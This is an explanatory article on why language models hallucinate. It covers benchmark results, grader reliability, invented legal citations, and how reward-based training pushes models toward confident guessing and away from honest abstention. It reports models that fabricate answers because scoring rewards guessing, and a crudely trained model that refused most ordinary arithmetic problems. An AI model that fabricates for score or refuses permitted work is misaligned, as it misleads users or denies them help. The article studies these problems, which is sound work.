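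SAFE might miss this kind of error because it uses only the short extracts that a search engine displays. It can also reject a true claim if the evidence is in a table or a footnote.

For coding, the grader looks at the whole response. A response fails if it installs a package that doesn't exist, imports something that doesn't exist, or calls a function that doesn't exist or doesn't accept the arguments given.

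The hallucination rates for two of the strongest models, in percent, were:

| Model | Coding | Law | Medicine | Research | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 25.7 | 44.8 | 85.6 | 84.0 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 29.0 | 33.0 | 29.2 | 29.6 | 30.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 32.2 | 33.5 | 74.0 | 75.3 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 15.8 | 35.6 | 48.8 | 52.6 | 38.2 |

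The average combines rates with different denominators. The rates for law, medicine and research are shares of claims, while the coding rate is a share of responses. A long program has many chances to contain one bad function call.

The 60% rate for Claude Opus 4.5 can also include true statements, because a true statement with the wrong source counts as a hallucination. In the legal domain, for example, the grader is told to reject a citation with a wrong year or page, and a claim that the source supports only in part. This is reasonable in a test of citations, since a lawyer can't use a correct rule attributed to the wrong case, but it gives higher rates than a test of truth alone would.

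The questions are also unusually hard. Half of the research questions are about papers with 5 to 30 citations, and the training text probably contains little about them. The models date from 2025, and each company's more capable models did better than its less capable ones, so today's leading models may well hallucinate less often.

Fan and colleagues ran a smaller experiment on when models admit ignorance, asking 350 short questions about artworks and papers that were either obscure or made up. The models abstained more often when the item was made up. This fits the evidence that a familiar name can make a model less likely to decline. The model may have learned enough about an obscure paper to attempt an answer, but not enough to get the details right.

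### What web search corrects

Search halved Claude Opus 4.5's overall rate, but it helped much more with some errors than with others. On the research questions, the two checks gave these error rates, in percent. The last column is the overall research rate minus the rate of reference errors, which gives the share of claims that cite a real source correctly but misreport it:

| Model | Reference errors | Content errors | Real source, unsupported claim |
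|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6 | 83.9 | 45.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 with search | 7.0 | 29.5 | 22.6 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning | 28.1 | 73.8 | 47.2 |
| GPT-5.2 with reasoning and search | 6.4 | 51.6 | 46.2 |

The drop in content errors overstates how much better the models became at reporting what a source contains. An invented paper can't support any claim, so nearly every reference error is also a content error, and removing invented papers lowers both rates. This accounts for almost all of GPT-5.2's improvement. With search, the model rarely cited a paper that didn't exist, but about 46 of every 100 claims still misreported a real one, compared with 47 without search.

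Fan and colleagues point out that paper titles appear all over the web, while the detailed findings are often only in the full text. The models couldn't open the PDFs their searches found, so they often had only a title and a summary and filled in the rest. Claude cited encyclopaedic sources much more often than GPT did, while GPT cited more research papers. Some of Claude's advantage may therefore come from choosing sources it could read. That is a sensible way to avoid errors, but it may not satisfy someone who asked for the original research.

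Two rates in the earlier table rose slightly with search, Claude's on coding and GPT-5.2's on law. Both increases are small enough to be due to chance.

Commercial legal products that retrieve documents before answering have the same problem. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Varun Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in leading AI legal research tools. HalluHard takes most of its legal questions from that study, but it tests different systems and scores them differently, so the similar rates may be a coincidence.

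### Later turns in a conversation

In law, research and medicine, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on. The model's input includes its earlier answers, so it can repeat a false reference or build on it, as in the snowballing experiments. On the research questions, between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256, and GPT-5.2 without reasoning repeated 34 of 166.

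These repetitions show that models copy their own mistakes, but they never repeated most of their false references, so copying may explain only part of the increase. The follow-up questions could explain some of the rest, because the model that played the user had instructions to ask specific questions, and a specific legal question is likely to require a rarer fact than a general one. To separate the two causes, researchers could ask the same follow-up after an answer with false references and after a corrected version of it.

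In coding, hallucination rates fell over the conversation. Fan and colleagues explain that these conversations usually start with a broad request to build something and then narrow to fixing one function, which gives the model fewer opportunities to make things up. The effect of a follow-up question therefore seems to depend on what it asks for, and long conversations do not always cause more hallucination.

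### Long answers and cautious ones

To save money, Fan and colleagues check only five randomly chosen claims from each answer. This prevents a few very long answers from dominating the average. They argue that it also keeps a model from looking accurate by making fewer and less informative claims, but it doesn't seem to. Five random claims from a cautious answer are, on average, as accurate as the whole answer, so a model can still improve its rate by being cautious.

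A fixed sample also doesn't show how many errors a user will encounter. With low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in 46.2% of the legal claims and cited 734 different references. With high effort, it hallucinated in 44.8% of them and cited 1,073. The rate hardly changed, but someone checking the references would have had nearly 50% more to look up.

GPT-5.2 gained more from reasoning. Its hallucination rate on the legal questions fell from 46.4% without reasoning to 28.8% with low effort, then rose to 33.5% with medium effort and fell to 25.7% with high effort. DeepSeek's reasoning model did no better than its ordinary version. More reasoning can help a model detect that it lacks evidence, but it also tends to produce longer and more detailed answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

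### How reliable are the graders?

People can check long answers well, but the work is slow and expensive. Min and colleagues paid about $4 to have each biography checked. Two postgraduate students needed around ten hours to check the claims in ten HalluHard answers, because they had to understand the papers first. Nearly all large tests therefore use a language model as the grader.

The students' labels let Fan and colleagues test three automatic graders on the same 120 or so claims, all of them from the research questions:

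| Comparison | Agreement on the reference | Agreement on the content |
|---|---|---|
| One student with the other | 93.5% | 92.5% |
| HalluHard's grader with the students | 97.0% | 87.9% |
| An OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 98.0% | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 94.0% | 81.8% |

All three graders were good at checking whether a source exists but worse at judging whether it supports a claim. The tested models also made most of their errors on whether sources supported their claims. HalluHard's grader agreed with the students most often on content and cost about a third as much as the OpenAI model. But because the sample of claims was so small, the standard error of its 87.9% agreement is about 3 points, so its lead over the OpenAI model could be due to chance.

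How much a grader's mistakes matter depends on the rate it is measuring. If the true rate is $r$, and the grader wrongly rejects a share $a$ of sound claims and wrongly accepts a share $b$ of unsupported ones, the measured rate is

$$r(1-b)+(1-r)a.$$

Suppose the grader makes each kind of mistake 12% of the time. A true rate of 84% would then be measured as 76%, and a true rate of 30% as 35%, so the benefit of search would still be clear. But a true rate of 1% would be measured as 13%, almost all of it from the grader's mistakes. Graders presumably make fewer mistakes on well-documented facts like those in LongFact. Still, as models improve, their graders have to improve at least as fast for the results to be meaningful.

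A grader can also get the average right while misjudging individual claims. Min and colleagues report an error below 2% for their automatic version of FActScore, but this measures the gap between its overall score and the human one, so mistakes in opposite directions cancel. Tossing a coin for every claim would give a score of 50%, only 7.5 points from the 42.5% that people gave InstructGPT. As a grader, ChatGPT classified individual facts more accurately than a small Llama model combined with a second method. But its overall scores for InstructGPT and for its own biographies were less accurate, because most of its mistakes were marking unsupported facts as supported. The Llama combination came closest to the human score for ChatGPT's biographies but was almost 10 points off for PerplexityAI's. Someone evaluating a new model wouldn't know in advance which grader to trust, and the researchers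 recommend using both.

### When the user supplies the document

Researchers measure closed-domain hallucination by giving the model a document and checking its answer against that document, so they don't have to search for evidence. The AI company Vectara runs a leaderboard based on summaries, where an error is a claim that the document doesn't support. Vectara introduced a harder dataset after the top models' scores became too close to tell apart.

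A low hallucination rate on such a test is weak evidence of what a model knows, because the prompt contains everything it needs. The rate shows how faithful the summaries are to the document, but the document itself may be wrong. Fan and colleagues object that these tests partly measure whether a model follows the instruction to use only the document. They are right, but someone who asks for a summary wants the model to follow that instruction.

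The FACTS suite shows how little one kind of score reveals about another. It includes a test of answers based on a supplied document, FACTS Grounding, alongside the closed-book questions of FACTS Parametric and a test with web search. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* gives these scores from the suite's launch:

| Model | Supplied document | Closed book | Web search |
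|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | 76.4% | 83.8% |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | 55.8% | 77.7% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | 30.6% | 73.2% |

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro nearly tied when given documents, but scored more than 20 points apart without any source. Gemini scored higher from memory than with a supplied document, which makes sense only because the two tests use different questions and scoring standards.

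Hacks/Hackers concludes from Gemini's overall score of 68.8% that the best AI gets facts wrong about a third of the time on these tasks. The overall score is the unweighted average of four tests, including one on images where Gemini scored 46.1%. Gemini may also have lost some points on closed-book questions by declining to answer rather than answering wrongly.

### Invented cases in court

All these tests use questions that researchers chose. Damien Charlotin, a researcher and law lecturer in Paris, instead collects errors that caused trouble in practice. His *AI Hallucination Cases* lists legal decisions about hallucinated material in court filings, mostly invented citations. He generally includes a case only if the court found or implied that a party had relied on such material.

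The list grew by an average of about five cases a day between the end of December 2025 and 10 October 2026. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions at the start of that period, roughly 90% of them from 2025. Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs* reported 1,600 cases from 35 countries in June 2026. According to the legal technology vendor Vaquill, the list had reached 2,184 by 10 October, including 1,492 from the United States.

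This growth doesn't show that models invent more cases than they used to. If lawyers write twice as many filings with AI while the share containing an invented case falls by a third, the number of affected filings still rises by a third. Judges and opposing lawyers may also have become better at spotting invented cases, and people may report more of them to Charlotin, whose database relies partly on such reports. Courts take time to rule, so a new entry may concern an old model.

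The database can't be used to calculate a rate because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented citations went unnoticed. To estimate one, researchers would have to draw a random sample of AI-assisted filings and check every citation, including those that no court had questioned. They would also have to decide whether to measure the share of citations that are invented or the share of briefs that contain at least one. If 2% of citations were invented and each brief had 30 citations, about 45% of briefs would contain an invented one, assuming the errors were independent.

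Courts have started to require lawyers to do this checking themselves. UNC Law Library quotes a new rule under which filings must verify that "the legal authorities identified exist and are accurately cited". HalluHard makes almost the same two checks. A lawyer who only checks whether each case exists will miss real cases that don't support the argument, and in HalluHard content errors were far more common than reference errors.

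## What later training and scoring do to hallucination

When asked for the birthday of someone it knows nothing about, a base model gives a date because a date usually follows such a question in text. Developers can change this in post-training, but the result depends on what they reward. Many training methods and nearly all popular benchmarks give credit for a right answer and none for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues argue that this is why hallucinations persist despite many techniques that reduce them.

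### From likely text to rewarded answers

Post-training on example answers still minimises the cross-entropy loss, so the model learns to predict text that the developers chose. In reinforcement learning, the model instead writes its own answers, a grader gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded answers more probable. The grader may be a program that checks the answer or a second model trained on people's ratings.

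Suppose a model gives one date for a battle a probability of 70% and another date 30%, and on similar questions each answer is right that often. These probabilities minimise the cross-entropy loss. But a model that samples its answers from them is right only $0.7\times0.7+0.3\times0.3=58\%$ of the time, while one that always gives the first date is right 70% of the time. A reward for right answers therefore pushes the probability of the first date towards 100%. The model becomes more accurate but also overconfident, because the evidence for that date is no stronger than before. Developers often limit this shift by adding a penalty for moving too far from the starting model.

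### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known measurement of this effect is the chart mentioned earlier from OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). The base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and the post-trained model was less so. The same post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality, so a model can become more factual and less well calibrated at the same time.

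GPT-4 is an old model, and multiple-choice questions test only single-letter answers. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) tested whole answers from many models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They asked each question 50 times and grouped the replies by meaning, as in semantic entropy. They measured the model's confidence as the share of replies in the largest group.

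Across more than 650 tests on trivia and mathematics, nearly all the base models, including small ones, were well calibrated when they answered directly. Many of the post-trained models were not, and most of those were overconfident. In a comparison that isolated the type of training, a Mistral base model and a version trained further on example answers were both fairly well calibrated. A third version, which had also learned from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, was much worse calibrated.

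Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to the training loss. Pretraining should remove overconfidence, by an argument like the earlier one for why $\delta$ is small, provided the model can tell from the question how its answers will be spread. Training on example answers uses the same loss, so it should preserve calibration too. The argument doesn't apply to training for reward, which uses a different objective.

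Some of the overconfidence comes from the conversational format. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that post-trained models are significantly more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user, as reported in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026). The study also proposes a way to reduce the effect without retraining. *BaseCal* (2026) instead uses signals from the base model to correct the confidence of its post-trained version.

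Kalai and colleagues write that a model should be poorly calibrated after post-training. Their theorem measures calibration by comparing a model's output with its training text, so a model that says "I don't know" where people would write a date becomes less calibrated, even though the change helps users. Overconfidence also makes the output differ from the text, but without helping users. A fall in calibration after post-training is therefore a problem only if it means that the model's confidence no longer tracks whether its answers are right.

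### Teaching a model facts it does not know

Training on example answers can cause hallucination in another way, even if every example is true. The examples may include facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Some researchers suspected that training on such facts teaches a model to make statements it has no grounds for.

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested the idea on a base version of Google's PaLM 2. To find out what the model knew, they first asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples, each time taking its most probable answer and 16 sampled ones. If all 170 answers were wrong, they counted the fact as unknown. For example, the model placed the town of Benedict in Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, but never in Hubbard County, the correct answer. About 36% of the facts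 were unknown by this test.

The researchers then trained the model on sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. When its results on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known facts and few of the unknown ones. If training stopped at that point, the unknown facts did almost no harm. After 50 passes, the model had learned everything in the set, and it got more test questions wrong when the set contained more unknown facts.

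A straight line describes the relation well. If $k$ and $u$ are the shares of the training set made up of known and unknown facts that the model has learned, then

$$\text{test accuracy (\%)}\approx 36.9+7.3\,k-8.3\,u.$$

When half of a set is known and half is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning both halves.

In the most extreme case, a model was trained only on facts it didn't know. On test questions that the original model had answered reliably, its accuracy was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% after 50 passes. Facts missing from pretraining can't explain these errors, since the original model knew the answers. Gekhman and colleagues use test accuracy as a proxy for hallucination, so they do not measure whether the model would have declined to answer if it could. They propose two simple remedies, stopping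 training early or filtering out the unknown facts. They also found that training on facts the model got right only some of the time produced higher accuracy than training on the facts it knew best (43.6% against 40.5%).

Later work suggests why the damage spreads to other questions. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a finding that a trained model answers unfamiliar questions by imitating the replies paired with unfamiliar examples in its training. The model therefore makes up a confident answer if those replies were confident statements of fact, but should say "I don't know" if that was the reply in training.

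### Why guessing wins

Suppose a grader gives 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including an abstention. Let $q_a$ be the probability, as far as the model can tell, that answer $a$ is right. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is right, so the $q_a$ add up to at least 1 and some $q_a$ must be above zero. Therefore

$$\max_a \mathbb{E}[\text{score of } a]=\max_a q_a>0=\mathbb{E}[\text{score of abstaining}].$$

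Abstaining is never the best choice, however little the model knows. Guessing a birthday at random has an expected score of 1/365, compared with zero for abstaining.

A penalty of $L$ points for each wrong answer changes this. As with the penalty that SimpleQA's makers suggested, a guess that is right with probability $q$ gains points on average only if $q-L(1-q)>0$, so the threshold is $t=L/(1+L)$:

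| Penalty $L$ | Threshold $t$ | Expected score if 60% sure | If 80% sure | If 95% sure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A grader can create the same incentive by giving zero points for errors and $t$ points for abstaining. With $L=3$, "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, and a model should answer only if it is more than 75% sure.

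Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks that appear on popular leaderboards, and only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even on WildBench, a model may score higher by guessing, because the scoring instructions assign 3 or 4 points out of 10 to a reply that doesn't help to solve the user's problem, and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some issues, such as hallucinations.

### The more accurate model with four times the errors

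OpenAI's SimpleQA figures, given earlier, showed o4-mini slightly ahead of a newer model on accuracy but with far more errors. Kalai and colleagues ran a similar comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, and added an instruction to guess:

| | Right | Wrong | Unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |
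| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

The older o4-mini is 4.6 points more accurate than the newer model, but it gives 56 more wrong answers per hundred questions. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses $L$ points, the two models tie when $16.0-20.8L=20.6-76.8L$, which gives $L\approx0.08$. o4-mini therefore scores higher only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about 8% of the credit for a correct one.

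The last two rows show that GPT-5-mini hadn't lost any knowledge. When told that only right answers counted and that it should guess if unsure, it became the more accurate model. It attempted about 62 more questions per hundred and got about 6 more right. Roughly 9% of the extra guesses were right, compared with 43% of the answers it gave without the instruction, so it had mostly been declining questions it would have got wrong.

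### Telling the model how it will be scored

Kalai and colleagues call a question "open rubric" if it includes the scoring rule, for example that correct answers earn 1 point and incorrect ones lose 1. Ordinary benchmarks have closed rubrics, so their questions don't show whether the model is in an exam that rewards guessing or a conversation in which a guess could do harm.

To show what this changes, the researchers took four leading models of early 2026 and added a simple check against hallucination. Each model answered a SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did, it gave the first one, and otherwise it abstained. In each cell below, the first number is the score without the check and the second is the score with it, in points out of 100:

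| Model | Accuracy, rule unstated | Net score, rule unstated | Accuracy, told to guess | Net score, told the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 43 → 52 | 71 → 73 | 46 → 55 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 5 → 28 | 50 → 51 | 18 → 30 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 2 → 21 | 49 → 51 | 22 → 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 7 → 14 | 46 → 47 | 14 → 17 |

The researchers' concern is that the check lowered every model's accuracy, as the first column shows, so a company that competed on accuracy would leave it out. Subtracting the net score from the accuracy gives the share of wrong answers. For GPT-5, the check reduced that share from 44% to 14%, but it also reduced the number of right answers by 7 per hundred questions.

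With the rule stated, the check improved every score. This is not very surprising, because the second column shows that a penalty of 1 was enough to favour the check even when the models weren't told about it. Where the models were told to guess, the researchers replaced the check with a step in which the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining. The gain in that column therefore shows that a second attempt helps a little, not that withholding answers can raise accuracy.

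Stating the rule had a clearer effect on the models. Without any check, all four had a higher net score when the penalty was stated, and Grok 4's rose from 2 to 22. With one exception, they also abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But they still abstained too little at penalties of 3 and 9, where all four scored below zero without the check and would have done better by answering nothing. The check, like semantic entropy, can miss a wrong answer if the model gives it twice.

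### Rewarding "I don't know"

Developers can also put the penalty into training. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. It samples several replies to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. If three replies are wrong and one is an abstention, the average is −0.75, so the abstention becomes more probable. If two are right, one is wrong and one is an abstention, the average is 0.25, so the abstention becomes less probable. Under a plain right-or-wrong reward, the model would learn nothing from the first group, because all four replies would get the same reward.

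They trained a small Llama model on one set of factual questions and tested it on four. The averages, with the share of withheld answers calculated as the remainder, were:

| Training | Right | Wrong | Withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Without documents** | | | |
| None beyond the original assistant | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% |
| Example answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% |
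| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | |
| None beyond the original assistant | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| Example answers | 41.1% | 58.9% | 0% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| TruthRL | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

Without documents, training on example answers did worst. Wei and colleagues suggest that it made the model give answers it didn't know, which fits the experiment on PaLM 2. Compared with the right-or-wrong reward, TruthRL led to about 43 fewer wrong answers and 6 fewer right ones per hundred questions, and left nearly half the questions unanswered. A small Qwen model trained with TruthRL left 68.5% unanswered, and its right answers fell from 22.7% to 18.6%.

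A model withholds more answers when the reward for abstaining is higher. On the questions from the training set's source, with documents, the Llama model withheld 15.4% of answers and got 26.9% wrong at a reward of −0.5. It withheld 24.0% and got 19.4% wrong at a reward of 0, and withheld 33.7% and got 15.8% wrong at 0.5. By the reasoning above, these rewards make answering worthwhile at confidences above 25%, 50% and 75%. Wei and colleagues prefer 0 because it has the highest net score, but the net score gives right and wrong answers equal weight. A hospital might reasonably choose 0.5 if wrong answers do more harm there than right ones do good.

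Crude methods can make a model far too cautious. One baseline, R-Tuning, sampled 256 answers to each training question and, if none was right, taught the model to reply "I don't know". This reduced errors on factual questions, but the resulting model declined 91.3% of the school arithmetic problems Wei and colleagues gave it and got 2.4% right, compared with 83.0% for the original model. TruthRL scored 84.6% on the same problems, so a model can learn to abstain without getting worse at arithmetic.

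Error penalties can also fail during training. *KARL* (2026) describes an "abstention trap". Early in training, a model gets few questions right, so a group of answers that includes an abstention usually includes no correct answer, and training on such a group favours abstaining. Once all the answers in a group are abstentions, their rewards are equal and the model stops learning before it has explored answers that might have been right. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) derives this kind of collapse mathematically and presents it as a caveat to the proposal by Kalai and his co-authors. TruthRL evidently avoided the collapse. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) also reports that moderate rewards for abstaining cut wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models.

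### Rewarding honest confidence

A model can instead answer every question and say how sure it is. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a Qwen base model to state a confidence $c$ after each answer. They used the reward

$$R=y-(c-y)^2,$$

where $y$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The squared term is the Brier score, which weather forecasters have long used. If the answer is right with probability $p$, the expected reward is highest when $c=p$, and it is then $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. The model therefore does best to give its most probable answer and to state its true chance of being right. At $p=0.7$, honesty earns 0.49 on average and claiming certainty earns 0.40.

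The choice of penalty matters because a logarithmic one, like that of the cross-entropy loss, can make an obviously wrong answer score higher than the model's best guess. A model that states 50% confidence and is right half the time would average $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ points. It would get zero by giving an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0%.

The researchers compared this reward with one based only on whether the answer was right. They measured expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. A model that always states 90% confidence but is right 60% of the time has an error of 0.30.

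| Training | Accuracy, trained task | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for honest confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained to report its confidence honestly lost about one point of accuracy on the trained task, which required combining facts from several paragraphs, some of which the researchers had removed. It still answered every question. On other tests, its calibration error was 0.21, which is large but less than half that of the model trained only to give correct answers. In a separate experiment on mathematics, the best-calibrated version was first trained on example analyses of uncertainty, and its accuracy on unrelated tasks dropped significantly.

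The base model's error of 0.53 does not necessarily contradict the finding that base models are well calibrated, because the two studies measured confidence differently. Damani and colleagues asked the model to state a percentage, whereas Nakkiran's group measured how often a model's answers agreed with each other. The SimpleQA paper found a similar gap between the two measures.

Training on examples can restore some of the calibration lost during reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) trained a Qwen3 model that had already been through reinforcement learning on its own correct solutions and on questions that required it to evaluate answers. Afterwards, its calibration error averaged 0.034 across seven benchmarks. We would expect this from Nakkiran and colleagues' account of the cross-entropy loss.

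If a model gives a false answer and says it is "20% sure", a user who ignores the stated confidence is still misinformed. For that reason, Kalai and colleagues think it may often be better to withhold the answer. The system with a confidence threshold described earlier would withhold low-confidence answers, and it could use a different threshold for each purpose, unlike a model trained to abstain at a single threshold.

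### Does reasoning training help?

Reasoning models usually learn from a right-or-wrong reward. The evidence on whether they hallucinate more is mixed, partly because it covers both the effect of this training and the separate effect of letting a trained model spend longer on an answer.

Right-or-wrong training seems to increase overconfidence. In the experiment by Damani and colleagues, it left accuracy on other tests nearly unchanged but raised the calibration error from 0.40 to 0.46. They also cite several 2025 reports, one from OpenAI, that reasoning models tend to hallucinate more than base models. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) found that the training worsened models' overconfidence on mathematics. Those models had calibration errors above 0.3 before the training, so it can't have caused all of the error.

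In TruthRL, the same kind of reward raised the small Llama model's share of wrong answers from 53.1% to 63.3% when it answered from memory, because it stopped abstaining and most of the new guesses were wrong. When the model was given documents, the share fell from 54.1% to 47.7%. The reward increased the Qwen model's errors in both conditions, so providing documents doesn't always offset the errors a model adds by guessing instead of abstaining.

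Longer reasoning in a finished model helps more often. OpenAI's post *Why Language Models Hallucinate* says that GPT-5 hallucinates less when it reasons, though the HalluHard results described earlier were mixed. Reasoning also changes calibration unexpectedly. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models became underconfident when they wrote out their working on school mathematics. The most common final answer was almost always right, but many of the 50 attempts at a problem reached a different one.

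The comparison of o4-mini and GPT-5-mini is probably the most informative. Both are reasoning models with similar accuracy, but one gave nearly four times as many wrong answers as the other. For questions like these, whether a model reasons evidently matters less than whether it declines to answer when it can't find the answer by reasoning.

### Is scoring the main cause?

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a penalty, so a closed rubric is closer to ordinary use. They reply that people also behave differently in exams and in conversation, and that a model which knows the rules can learn to make the same distinction. However, a model might learn to obey stated penalties and still guess when nobody states one. GPT-5's net score was 5 without a stated penalty and 18 with one, which suggests that this does happen. A developer could reduce such guessing by writing a penalty into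 an assistant's hidden instructions, set high for medical advice and low for a pub quiz.

Excessive caution is the opposite risk. As on AA-Omniscience, a model that always abstains can beat many real models on net score, yet it would be useless. The researchers address this by testing each model at several penalties for wrong answers, including none. Abstaining gains nothing when there is no penalty, so a model can do well across the range only if it knows a lot and judges its own knowledge well.

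It is less certain that scoring is the main reason hallucinations persist. Base models hallucinate before anyone grades them, for the statistical reasons already given, and Gekhman's experiment produced more errors without any reward for guessing. OpenAI writes in its post that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that scoring acts indirectly, because companies choose data, methods and models by their scores and so drop changes that would make a model more honest but less accurate. The consistency experiment shows which version of a model would rank higher, but not that any company decided on that basis. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it was less accurate on SimpleQA than o4-mini, so accuracy on such a test does not always determine which model a company releases.

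The post also argues that more accurate models won't solve the problem, because some questions have no available answer and accuracy therefore can't reach 100%. It argues that small models can recognize their limits too. A small model with no ability in Māori can simply answer "I don't know" to a question in Māori, while one with a little ability has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. The post predicts that a few dedicated hallucination tests will have little effect while hundreds of other tests reward guessing.

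Three of the Nature paper's four authors, Kalai, Nachum and Zhang, worked at OpenAI. The fourth, Vempala, is at Georgia Tech and declared no competing interests. Blaming the whole field's benchmarks is convenient for a company that sets its own training rewards. This doesn't affect the proof about guessing, which anyone can check, and the code for the experiment is public. The claim about what drives developers is harder to verify. OpenAI's staff are well placed to know, but the paper gives no example of a company rejecting a more honest model because it scored lower.
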